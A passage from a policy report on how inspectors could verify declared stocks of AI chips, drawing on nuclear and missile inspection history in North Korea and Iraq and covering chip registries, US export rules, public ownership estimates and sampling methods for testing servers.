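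The inspectors could look for the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Another party gave the agency satellite pictures of two likely waste stores at the Nyongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors had visited one of them in September 1992, and their hosts had told them the building had a single storey. Older pictures showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

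The agency asked informally to take samples at both sites, then on 9 February 1993 formally demanded a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council.

The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but they could not force their way in. Samples from the two sites might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had, which was presumably what it most wanted to hide. North Korea could also threaten to quit the treaty that gave inspectors their rights. Meanwhile, evidence could be lost. In May 1994 Blix warned that the agency might soon be unable to tell whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from its reactor, because inspectors could not take proper samples (Los Angeles Times,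 *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*, 1994). The IAEA never managed to verify the 1992 declaration, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iraq: 817 of 819 missiles

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Iraq handed over some missiles, hid others and then destroyed many of those in secret in July and October 1991.

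At the core of its missile force were 819 Scuds, which it had imported from the Soviet Union. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) accounts for 817 of them:

| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Used in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 |
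| Used in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 83 |
| **Total** | **817** |

Most of this seemingly near-perfect accounting rested on Iraq's own documents, which other sources confirmed only in some cases. The best physical evidence was for the 85 missiles Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. Inspectors had the debris analysed in French, Russian and American laboratories and identified the remains of 83 missiles, partly by using a numbered engine part.

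The rest of the missile account was much worse. Iraq said it had buried nine truckloads of engine parts and related equipment at a site called Al Alam. When inspectors dug there in September 1997, everything they recovered fitted into one 12-ton truck and covered only 10 to 15% of the major engine components. Iraq then said for the first time that its own people had dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them down, but it produced no documents to support this. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which passed on UNSCOM's final accounts, there were also no remains of about 50 missile warheads and no inventory for more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel. Iraq said it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Inspectors found a dozen other such shells, and after seven years their contents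 were still at least 94% pure.

Iraq had also lied often enough to make its innocent explanations hard to believe. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then released a large cache of documents, and UNSCOM realised Iraq had misled it for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw favourable conclusions that it had based on Iraq's word.

### From missing records to hidden missiles

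Outsiders came to treat these gaps as signs of a hidden arsenal. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM from 1997, argued that the missing fuel was useful only in Scuds, so any that Iraq still had "points to the possibility that Scud missiles are retained" (quoted by the news agency JTA). In February 1999 the British defence secretary, George Robertson, told Parliament that UNSCOM believed it had accounted for all but two Scuds, but that Iraq might still have a small number because it could make components itself and inspectors were unsure about some of the destruction (Hansard, 1999). By 2002 a British government report, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, claimed that Iraq had kept up to 20 Scuds of a longer-range type.

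After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its officials. Its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) concludes that Iraq probably had no Scuds after 1991. Iraq had hidden two in 1991, hoping to copy them, but former officials said it had destroyed both by December. The head of Iraq's military industries had believed that two to four missiles survived, because Saddam Hussein's son Qusay had seemed irritated when a colleague kept asking about the discrepancy.

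The team also recovered an Iraqi list of all 819 serial numbers, apparently never given to the UN. The list left three missiles unexplained. An engine swap before a test flight in 1990 seems to account for one. Parts that Iraq linked to the other two turned up in the debris in 1992, one with an illegible number, but were missing when someone checked again in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group still considered the accounts of those two incomplete. It also found that Iraq had apparently based its declaration of the secret destruction on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, without matching serial numbers. Some of the contradictions that looked like deceit probably arose because witnesses misremembered.

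Other gaps did reflect false declarations. In its review of the findings, UNSCOM's successor noted that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of anthrax that it never declared, although most witnesses said that Iraq destroyed its bulk stocks in 1991 (UNMOVIC, 2004). The 550 mustard shells remained unexplained, and one new account placed them with an elite Iraqi unit as late as March 2003. The Survey Group found 53 old chemical munitions but no stockpile. Even with free access to the country, it could not account for two Scud missiles, the same number that UNSCOM had been unable to account for.

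### What carries over to numbered hardware

For chips, the most useful lesson from Iraq is that a seller's records can show what a country imported but not what happened to it afterwards. Once the parties agreed that Iraq had imported 819 Scuds, the dispute over imported missiles narrowed to two. Nobody could set an upper limit on the number of missiles made in Iraq, which is why Robertson's suspicion rested partly on local production. Serial numbers also give inspectors specific items to ask for. Kelley recalls that specialists on Iraq's centrifuges searched for the exact serial numbers of machines that foreign firms had delivered. But Iraq's difficulty was proving what had happened to its missiles after delivery, and a complete set of Soviet invoices wouldn't have helped with that.

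Suppliers' records are better evidence than the declarer's own, mainly because the declarer can't rewrite them. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. UNSCOM wrote that this undermined the starting point of the whole chemical weapons account. Iraq took the document back. Suppliers' records can also be hard to get. UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions in 1999, and South Africa withheld shipping papers to protect the firms and countries that had sold it uranium.

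The parties should also agree on which identification numbers to use. In Iraq, inspectors labelled buildings with numbers from American maps, and Iraqi officials adopted them. When documents with Iraq's own numbering turned up, the officials refused to say how the two systems matched. Inspectors worked hard to match them, often without success. A chip declaration should therefore give the manufacturer's serial number beside whatever label the owner uses.

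Unsupervised destruction permanently weakens an inventory because inspectors have only the owner's word for what happened to the item, and even an honest owner may be unable to prove its account later. South Africa also dismantled its bombs in secret, but it kept the uranium, so inspectors could measure it and compare the result with its records. A shredded chip leaves no comparable material to check. This is a good reason for the Scher draft's rule that a retired chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Inspectors also have to be careful about what they destroy. Kelley regrets that the nuclear team in Iraq, afraid that its mission would end early, destroyed centrifuge parts before anyone had studied them properly.

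A discrepancy deserves more or less weight depending on whether the state cooperates, and the best sign of cooperation is how the state responds when inspectors ask for more. South Africa produced thousands of old records, and its discrepancy shrank. Iraq's explanations kept changing, usually after inspectors had disproved the previous one. A cooperative manner isn't enough by itself, since South Africa was helpful throughout 1992 without disclosing its bombs. Late cooperation also may not restore trust. Iraq cooperated extensively with the nuclear inspectors in early 2003, and by Kelley's account they documented that it had no nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead.

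In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, which was reasonable because Iraq controlled the evidence. Inspectors can refuse to certify a declaration because the records are poor, but to claim that a hidden stock exists they need positive evidence, such as North Korea's mismatched samples. Iraq's two missing Scuds never provided that evidence. A chip custodian should keep these two judgments separate in its reports, because governments may otherwise treat unaccounted-for chips as proof of a hidden stock.

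The three cases are a small and unusual sample. South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted to prove it, while Iraq had just lost a war and had to admit inspectors almost anywhere. A rich country that agreed to give up its chips while keeping its army would probably fall somewhere between these two.

Chip inventories would also be much larger. Two missing missiles out of 819 is about 0.24%, and the same rate in an inventory of a million chips would leave about 2,400 unaccounted for, enough for a substantial cluster. Chip records would also contain many more innocent errors, because data centers constantly replace, return and resell hardware, while missiles mostly stay in storage until they are fired. Hidden chips leave no waste for inspectors to find.

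All three declarations also came from states. Unlike North Korea, which threatened to withdraw from its treaty, a company that hands its chips to its own government can't opt out of the law, and a court can order a search of its buildings. If the United States or China declared its chips, inspectors would have less leverage than they had over North Korea, because either country could veto any Security Council action against it.

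## How many chips should there be, according to outside records?

Inspectors in Iraq could start from an agreed figure of 819 imported missiles. A custodian of AI chips needs a similar figure from someone other than the party giving up the chips. Inspectors could assemble one for most advanced AI chips, because nearly all of them pass through a handful of factories that keep detailed records. An independent figure is much harder to get for chips that a state makes itself.

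### One chip's paper trail

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, prints about 60 copies of the Nvidia H100 design, called dies, on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres wide. It marks each wafer with a number and can record where on the wafer each die sat. Some dies then fail testing, so the number of wafers sets only an upper limit on the number of chips.

A packaging plant joins a working die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory made mostly by two or three companies. The finished chip can be identified by a code on its package and a cryptographic key stored permanently in its silicon. An electronics manufacturer mounts the chip on a board with a serial number, and a server maker puts eight of these boards in a chassis. The server then goes to a data center, where staff label it and enter it in an inventory system.

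| Stage | Who holds the record | Identifier | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Foundry, usually TSMC | Wafer number, position of the die | A front company may have placed the order |
| Package | Packaging and testing firms, memory makers | Package code, key in the silicon | Someone sells chips that the records list as scrap |
| Board | Electronics manufacturer, chip designer | Board serial number | A repair replaces one board with another |
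| Server and rack | Server maker | Chassis and rack serial numbers | The designer's books show the server maker as the buyer |
| Resale | Distributors and resellers | Invoices and shipping papers | A reseller sells to someone unknown to the designer |
| Data center | Owner or host | Asset label, rack position | The owner can edit the record |

The records are usually weakest between the server maker and the data center. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Nvidia may therefore know which server maker received a board but not who has it now. Chips are probably easier to trace to a big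 cloud company, which orders in bulk and needs the manufacturer's support, than to a small firm that buys second-hand servers.

Repairs can cause innocent discrepancies. When a technician replaces a faulty board, the serial number in the rack changes. The old board may go back to the manufacturer, who could refurbish it and send it to another customer. An inspector who works only from the original invoice will find a listed chip missing and an unlisted one in its place.

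### Why outsiders can keep their own count

A few companies control each step of production, so inspectors could cover most of the world's AI chips with records from perhaps a dozen firms. Many of these chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone or laptop processors because they carry so much high-bandwidth memory.

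The memory makers are separate companies from the foundry, so their sales give inspectors a second count. An H100 uses five working stacks of memory. Suppose packaging plants report 48,000 finished H100s, which would need 240,000 stacks. If the memory makers delivered 300,000 stacks for that model, the extra 60,000 would be enough for another 12,000 chips. The plants might have ruined or stored some of the extra stacks, but inspectors could ask to see those stacks. Inspectors in South Africa used electricity records similarly. The check works only if the firms report by chip model, because different models use different amounts of memory.

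These firms treat their customers' orders as trade secrets, so a custodian would need either legal power to obtain them or to promise confidentiality in a way the firms trusted. If TSMC alone refused, most of the count would be missing.

### When the state controls both sides of the books

An outside record is useful mainly because the seller has no reason to protect the buyer. That isn't true of Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei is a Chinese company that sells them almost entirely in China. Epoch AI assigns all of them to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. It also estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

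Suppose the Chinese government wanted to keep 50,000 Ascend chips off its declaration. If a Chinese plant had made them, the government could tell the plant, Huawei and the buyer to leave the chips out of their books, and inspectors who compared all three sets would find no discrepancy.

Some evidence would remain abroad, such as sales records for manufacturing machines and imported memory. But these records only show how many chips a plant could have made, and the range is wide. If a plant processed 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and outsiders knew only that between 40% and 70% of the dies worked, their estimate would range from 240,000 to 420,000 chips. To narrow that range, inspectors would need the plant's test results and a way to check its scrap. A handover by China would therefore have to include access to chip factories as well as data centers.

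The United States has a milder version of this problem. Google designs its own TPUs and has kept most of them, so inspectors can't check those chips against sales to outside customers. Washington could also pressure Nvidia and the American cloud companies. But TSMC is in Taiwan and two of the main memory makers are in South Korea, so Washington would find it harder to rewrite their records. Chinese inspectors might still distrust those records, since both places depend on American military support.

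### How a chip registry would work

Sellers' records show who first received a chip, and a chip registry would also track every later owner. The idea dates from at least 2023, when Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying limits on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training for inspectors to examine. Because a party could defeat this by gathering chips nobody knew about, Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald also recommended a chip registry that year, to help the United States enforce its export controls.

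No full registry exists, but the nuclear accounts suggest how one could work.

The manufacturer registers each chip in the database after its final test, recording its identifier, model and location. Registering chips earlier would add dies that never worked, and waiting until they were installed in servers would give someone time to take a chip before it was recorded.

The seller and the buyer both report each sale or move, and the registry entry changes only when the two reports match. If the seller reports 800 chips and the buyer reports 792, the registry's staff investigate the eight-chip discrepancy, as nuclear inspectors do with a shipper/receiver difference. One report can cover a whole server to save work, provided the registry lists the chips inside. Repairs must also be reported.

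**Retirement.** As in the Scher draft, a chip stays on its owner's account until an inspector certifies that it has been destroyed. Owners will probably complain about storing dead chips until then.

Inspectors audit the inventory by choosing entries at random and asking to see those chips. They should also choose chips at random in the data center and look for their entries, because the first test cannot reveal an unregistered chip.

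On the day of a handover, the custodian would add up the registry entries under the party's name to get the book inventory, which inspectors would compare with their count. A chip that disappears would stay on the account of the last owner who reported it, and that owner would have to explain what happened. The registry can't prevent theft, and smugglers won't report their purchases, but inspectors would at least know whom to ask, which they often don't when all they have is a sales invoice.

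Both sides also have to accept whoever runs the registry. A US Commerce Department database might work well if an American company handed its chips to Washington, but China would be unlikely to accept it as proof of how many chips the United States had.

### How far US law has got

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, is the closest thing the United States has to a registry mandate. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, and that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Politico report of the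 same endorsement. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances look good, but both chambers still have to vote on the final text.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce would choose among about four options, including location signals and on-site audits or inventories. The act could therefore lead to a chip-by-chip registry, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give an owner time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, since nuclear inspectors have had to guard against borrowed material for the same reason.

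For a handover, the act's bigger limitation is that the quoted text covers only chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. If OpenAI's suppliers had to account for their American clusters, the act would have produced no records of chips that went straight to those data centers.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile made rules of its own. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

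- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.
- A licence is also necessary anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 758 H100s.
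- Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary chose the five countries because they presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule will give Commerce more licences and exporters' reports, which a custodian could later compare with a declaration, though none of the listed changes creates a registry. A licence shows only what a company had permission to ship, so inspectors would still need delivery records. The third change may help where the records begin, at the foundry, which can mistake a front company for a real customer.

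Nvidia has also begun to collect some of this information. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia had first presented its fleet-monitoring software as optional, for customers to install themselves. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, equal to less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024 alone.

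### What the industry says

Chip companies have argued that tracking is unproven, expensive and bad for sales. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents them, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia later decided to require its own tool, which makes it harder to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for identifying chips that are running and connected.

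Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites cost estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that favours verification. A software update might cost less than $1 million. Location checks would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, which is trivial for an industry this size. The estimate excludes following up suspicious results, which would probably cost more. BIS is short of money and staff, and Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests that exporters or independent auditors could do some of the checking. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

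The companies also worry that foreign customers will see tracking as surveillance and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Supporters reply that location checks need neither a remote off-switch nor access to customers' data. In 2025 they could add that Huawei was far behind in quality and volume. The companies' objection is weaker against a registry, which adds nothing to the chip. But a registry would reveal how many chips each customer had bought, and some governments may dislike that just as much.

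Location checks built into chips would supplement a registry but could not replace it. The most promising type measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server, which gives a maximum distance between them. CSET compared five categories of methods for its 2026 report, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timing signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals did. But as Avellar notes, the signals reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, when paper records are also weakest.

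### What public data can reconstruct

Researchers without access to company books have to infer chip sales from revenue. Epoch AI estimates how many chips a designer has sold from its reported revenue, the chips' average price, and any direct disclosures. If Nvidia earned $10 billion from a chip that sold for $30,000 on average, it sold about 333,000 of them. If the average price was actually $25,000, it sold 400,000, so a modest error in the price can change the estimate by tens of thousands of chips.

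Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts estimate each company's share. For instance, they attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is roughly 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI compares these shares with the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. Meta's share had been about 11%, but that would have meant the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia fell in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Finally, it runs the model many times with different plausible values and reports the median result and a range.

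Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It estimates how many chips xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX now owns, has from the capacity of xAI's data centers. For China, it adds Huawei's own chips to sales of the weaker models that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. It counts all Google TPUs as Google's.

Figures for a single company can differ widely. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, but never confirmed whether it did. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Applying an 11% revenue share to Epoch AI's total of 2.7 million chips would give about 297,000, though shares of revenue and chips differ slightly because big customers pay less per chip. An inspector relying on these sources would still face a gap of 116,000 chips for one buyer in one year.

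Figures derived from Epoch AI's data give a world total of about 20.2 million, almost certainly measured in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 rather than physical chips. Named companies outside China hold 15.7 million (78%), Chinese customers 1.12 million (about 5.5%) and everyone else 3.36 million (17%). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, and China's share at just over 5%. Both fit a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published earlier in 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

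The stock must have grown a lot since then, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia delivered almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The figures count cumulative sales, so they include chips that have since failed but not chips still in a vendor's warehouse. Epoch AI also doesn't count smuggled chips as Chinese. A smuggled Nvidia chip is presumably still in the world total, since Nvidia sold it to somebody, but attributed to the wrong owner.

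A custodian could use these estimates to catch a very large lie, but not a small one. If Google declared 2 million H100-equivalents, the declaration would clearly be far too low, because Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million. But that range is 1.4 million wide, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of China. The 3.36 million in the "everyone else" group are harder to check, because public data doesn't show whom to ask for a declaration. Public estimates could help a custodian decide which companies to question first, but it would need the sellers' delivery records to calculate a chip gap.

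### Chips sold before the registry opened

A registry that starts today would miss all the chips already in use. The manufacturers could add many of them from old delivery and warranty records, but those records will often trace chips only as far as a server maker or a reseller. Nuclear inspectors needed years for a similar reconstruction in South Africa.

Some people think the problem will solve itself because new production will soon far exceed the existing stock. Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents exist when the registry opens, and manufacturers add 20 million in the first year, 40 million in the second and 80 million in the third. By the end of the third year, the old chips would make up an eighth of the total, and their share would keep falling as they wore out. Nvidia's recent growth makes this scenario fairly realistic.

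Scher and colleagues reply that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share. If owners can't account for 1% of the old stock in this example, 200,000 H100-equivalents are missing. Three years later, they would be only 0.125% of the world's total, but anyone who kept them working could do as much with them as before. They would be enough for 125 clusters of 1,600 H100s, and each cluster could, in about a week, complete a training run that the Scher draft bans.

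Which side is right depends on the purpose of the handover. If governments mainly want to stop a rival from getting ahead, the share matters, because a few old chips would give little advantage over someone with millions of new ones. If they want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model at all, the absolute number matters. The argument from growth also assumes that production continues. An agreement strict enough to make states give up their chips might well limit the manufacture of new ones, in which case the old stock would remain a large part of the total for years.

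Missing chips become a little less of a concern over time, since chips in use last only a few years. But a party could make a secret reserve last longer by storing its chips switched off. The custodian would do better to set an early deadline for owners to register existing chips, and offer an amnesty to those who bought them illegally. Owners with something to hide would still ignore the deadline, but registrations from honest owners would leave inspectors fewer chips to trace through old invoices. Most of the remaining work would concern buyers who had never dealt directly with the manufacturers.

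## How can inspectors confirm that the declared chips are present and real?

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 eight-chip servers at three sites, and sellers' records suggest the same total. Inspectors still have to check that the servers are there and contain working H100s. Most of the steps for doing this appear in proposals by Baker, by Scher and Thiergart, and by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

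### From the freeze to the first count

The inspection should begin with a freeze on moving chips. From an agreed hour, nobody may bring chips into a site, take them out or move them between racks without an inspector's approval. The chips can keep running during the freeze. Inspectors need people at the exits from that hour, even if the counting starts later.

The owner then gives the inspectors a list for each site, with a floor plan, the servers in each rack, and the serial numbers of the servers and chips. The list should describe the site at the moment of the freeze. Because the freeze is already in force, the owner can't rearrange its hardware to fit the list. Any chips that arrive later go into a locked room and onto a separate list.

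Next, the inspectors go through every room and count the racks and servers. This is quick, but it doesn't confirm that the chips are there, because a server's case may be empty. In newer hardware, they also have to count the trays in each rack. A GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips in 18 trays of four, so a rack missing two trays looks nearly complete but is eight chips short.

The building may also contain more chips than the owner declared, and Baker considers several ways to hide them. The owner can place extra servers among the declared ones, so inspectors should count everything in the server rooms, not only the items on the list. Chips can also be hidden in offices and storerooms that supposedly contain none, or in a secret room, which inspectors might find by comparing the building with its floor plan. Staff can also move chips from a room inspectors haven't checked to one they have. To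 prevent this, Baker would post inspectors at interior doors as well as the outer exits. The site's electricity use gives a rough check on the total.

### Why all the sites must freeze together

Suppose the company has only 90,000 chips. It declares 50,000 at site A, 30,000 at site B and 20,000 at site C, but site C has just 10,000. Inspectors visit A on Monday and find all 50,000. That night, the company trucks 10,000 of them to C, where the inspectors arrive on Thursday. All three counts match the declaration, and the inspectors report 100,000 chips.

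An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so this trick would mean moving roughly 160 tonnes of equipment in three days. Installing it all in racks would be difficult, but the company could avoid this by declaring the chips at C as boxed spares. Hiding a smaller shortfall would be much easier, since one or two trucks could carry 1,000 chips. Inspectors would notice if the same serial numbers appeared at both sites, so the company would also have to change the labels.

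The most direct way to prevent chips from being moved between sites and counted twice is to count every site at the same time, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do with two plants. This takes a full counting team for each site, and a large cloud company may have dozens of sites. Freezing chip movements needs fewer people, because one team can travel between sites while a few inspectors at each site watch the exits. But the freeze has to last until the team finishes the last site. Servers will fail during that time, so inspectors have to approve and record each repair in which technicians replace parts.

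A freeze at one company's sites doesn't stop the company from borrowing chips beforehand. A lab could rent 1,000 chips from a friendly cloud provider a week before the freeze and return them after the count. Inspectors should ask where recent arrivals came from and check the answer with the supplier. Baker also suggests requiring sites under regular inspection to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. Otherwise an operator could always say that the chips an inspector asked to see had left the day before.

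### What a label can't show

Each server has a serial number on a sticker on the outside, usually with a barcode, so inspectors can scan a whole room in hours. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors catalogue the chips' identifiers and compare them with the declared inventory. But anyone can move a sticker, and it identifies only the server. The chips' own numbers are on boards inside the case.

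In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas in the company's warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. One defendant and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers.

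The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) identifies it as Supermicro, which is not a defendant. One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Liaw is due in court in May 2027 and that the third defendant remains at large. Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account, but no court has yet tested the allegations against the other two.

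EconoTimes also reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. That may well have been an accurate count of the boxes in the warehouse, but confirming which chips they held would have required a working test rather than a label check. If half of the servers had been replicas, switching on five at random would have given the auditors a 97% chance of finding at least one replica.

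Auditors also need to be independent of the party they inspect. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes an allegation that one company auditor was "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense" when he should have been at an inspection. The custodian should pay its inspectors' expenses and send them in pairs.

### Testing the running hardware

Inspectors can read the serial numbers and models of the chips in a working server through the software that runs the chips, and often also through a small management computer built into the server. They then compare these with the declaration and the label. A mismatch may only reflect a repair, so inspectors should ask for the repair record before they suspect fraud.

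A dishonest owner could alter the software to display whatever the declaration lists. Inspectors can make this harder by disconnecting the server from the network and starting it from a drive they brought. A sophisticated owner might also have altered the software built into the server's components, which a clean drive doesn't replace. Inspectors therefore need a test that only a real chip can pass.

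One option is to time a calculation. The inspectors give each chip about 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations to perform, using fresh random numbers so that the owner can't prepare the answers. An H100 running at 60% of its peak speed would finish in about a minute. An A100, Nvidia's previous data center chip, would need almost two minutes even at full speed. The inspectors can also fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data and read it back. They should test all eight chips in the server at once, or one good chip could do the calculations for missing ones. Disconnecting the network prevents the server from sending the calculations to chips elsewhere.

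These tests show that a server contains eight chips with the speed and memory of an H100, but not which eight, so inspectors still need the serial numbers to make sure they haven't tested the same chips at another site. A chip could prove its identity by signing a random message with the secret key in its silicon, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect the key well enough against a determined state.

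Some servers will fail the test because they are broken. Inspectors should open any server that fails and examine its boards. A dead H100 still counts as present, but an empty case or a replica does not.

### How many servers to test

Inspectors could read serial numbers from all 12,500 servers over the network in a day or so, but they can only disconnect and test a fraction of them by hand. The number depends on how many false servers they want to be able to detect. By a standard approximation, it is:

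n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

- N is the number of servers on the list.
- d is the number of false ones among them, meaning servers that are missing, empty or replicas.
- β is the risk the inspectors accept of choosing only genuine servers. The detection probability is 1 − β, so β is 0.05 for 95% detection.
- n is the number of servers they must test.

The formula is based on the probability that the sample misses every false server. If inspectors test n of N servers, they miss any given false server with probability 1 − n/N, so they miss all d false servers with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The pool of other servers shrinks slightly with each miss, so the formula subtracts (d − 1)/2 from N to correct for this. Setting the combined probability equal to β and solving for n gives the result.

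If 125 of the 12,500 servers are false, which is 1% of them and 1,000 chips:

n ≈ (12,500 − 62) × (1 − 0.05^(1/125)) ≈ 12,438 × 0.02368 ≈ 295

If only 12 are false:

n ≈ (12,500 − 5.5) × (1 − 0.05^(1/12)) ≈ 12,494.5 × 0.2209 ≈ 2,760

| False servers | Chips missing | Servers to test for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1,000 | 295 |
| 12 | 96 | 2,760 |
| 2 | 16 | 9,705 |
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 |

Baker's simpler formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same server twice. It gives about 298 tests for 125 false servers and 3,119 for 12. It hardly changes the smaller sample but makes the larger one 13% bigger.

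Sampling therefore detects large frauds with few tests but needs many to detect small ones. To detect a loss of 16 chips, which is the limit in the Scher draft, inspectors would have to test more than three quarters of the servers, so they might as well test them all. The sample also has to grow with the inventory if the parties want to detect a fixed number of missing chips. With 125,000 servers, inspectors would need only about 298 tests to detect fraud if 1% of the servers were false, but that 1% now represents 10,000 chips. They would need about 2,960 tests to detect 1,000 missing chips.

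The number of tests needed also depends on how the owner removes the chips. If it takes one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors need only about 36 tests, provided each test covers all eight chips in a server. An owner who knows this would remove whole servers instead.

All these figures assume that a test always exposes a false server. If a test works only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many tests. Reading labels would almost never expose a good replica, so it would be of little use however large the sample.

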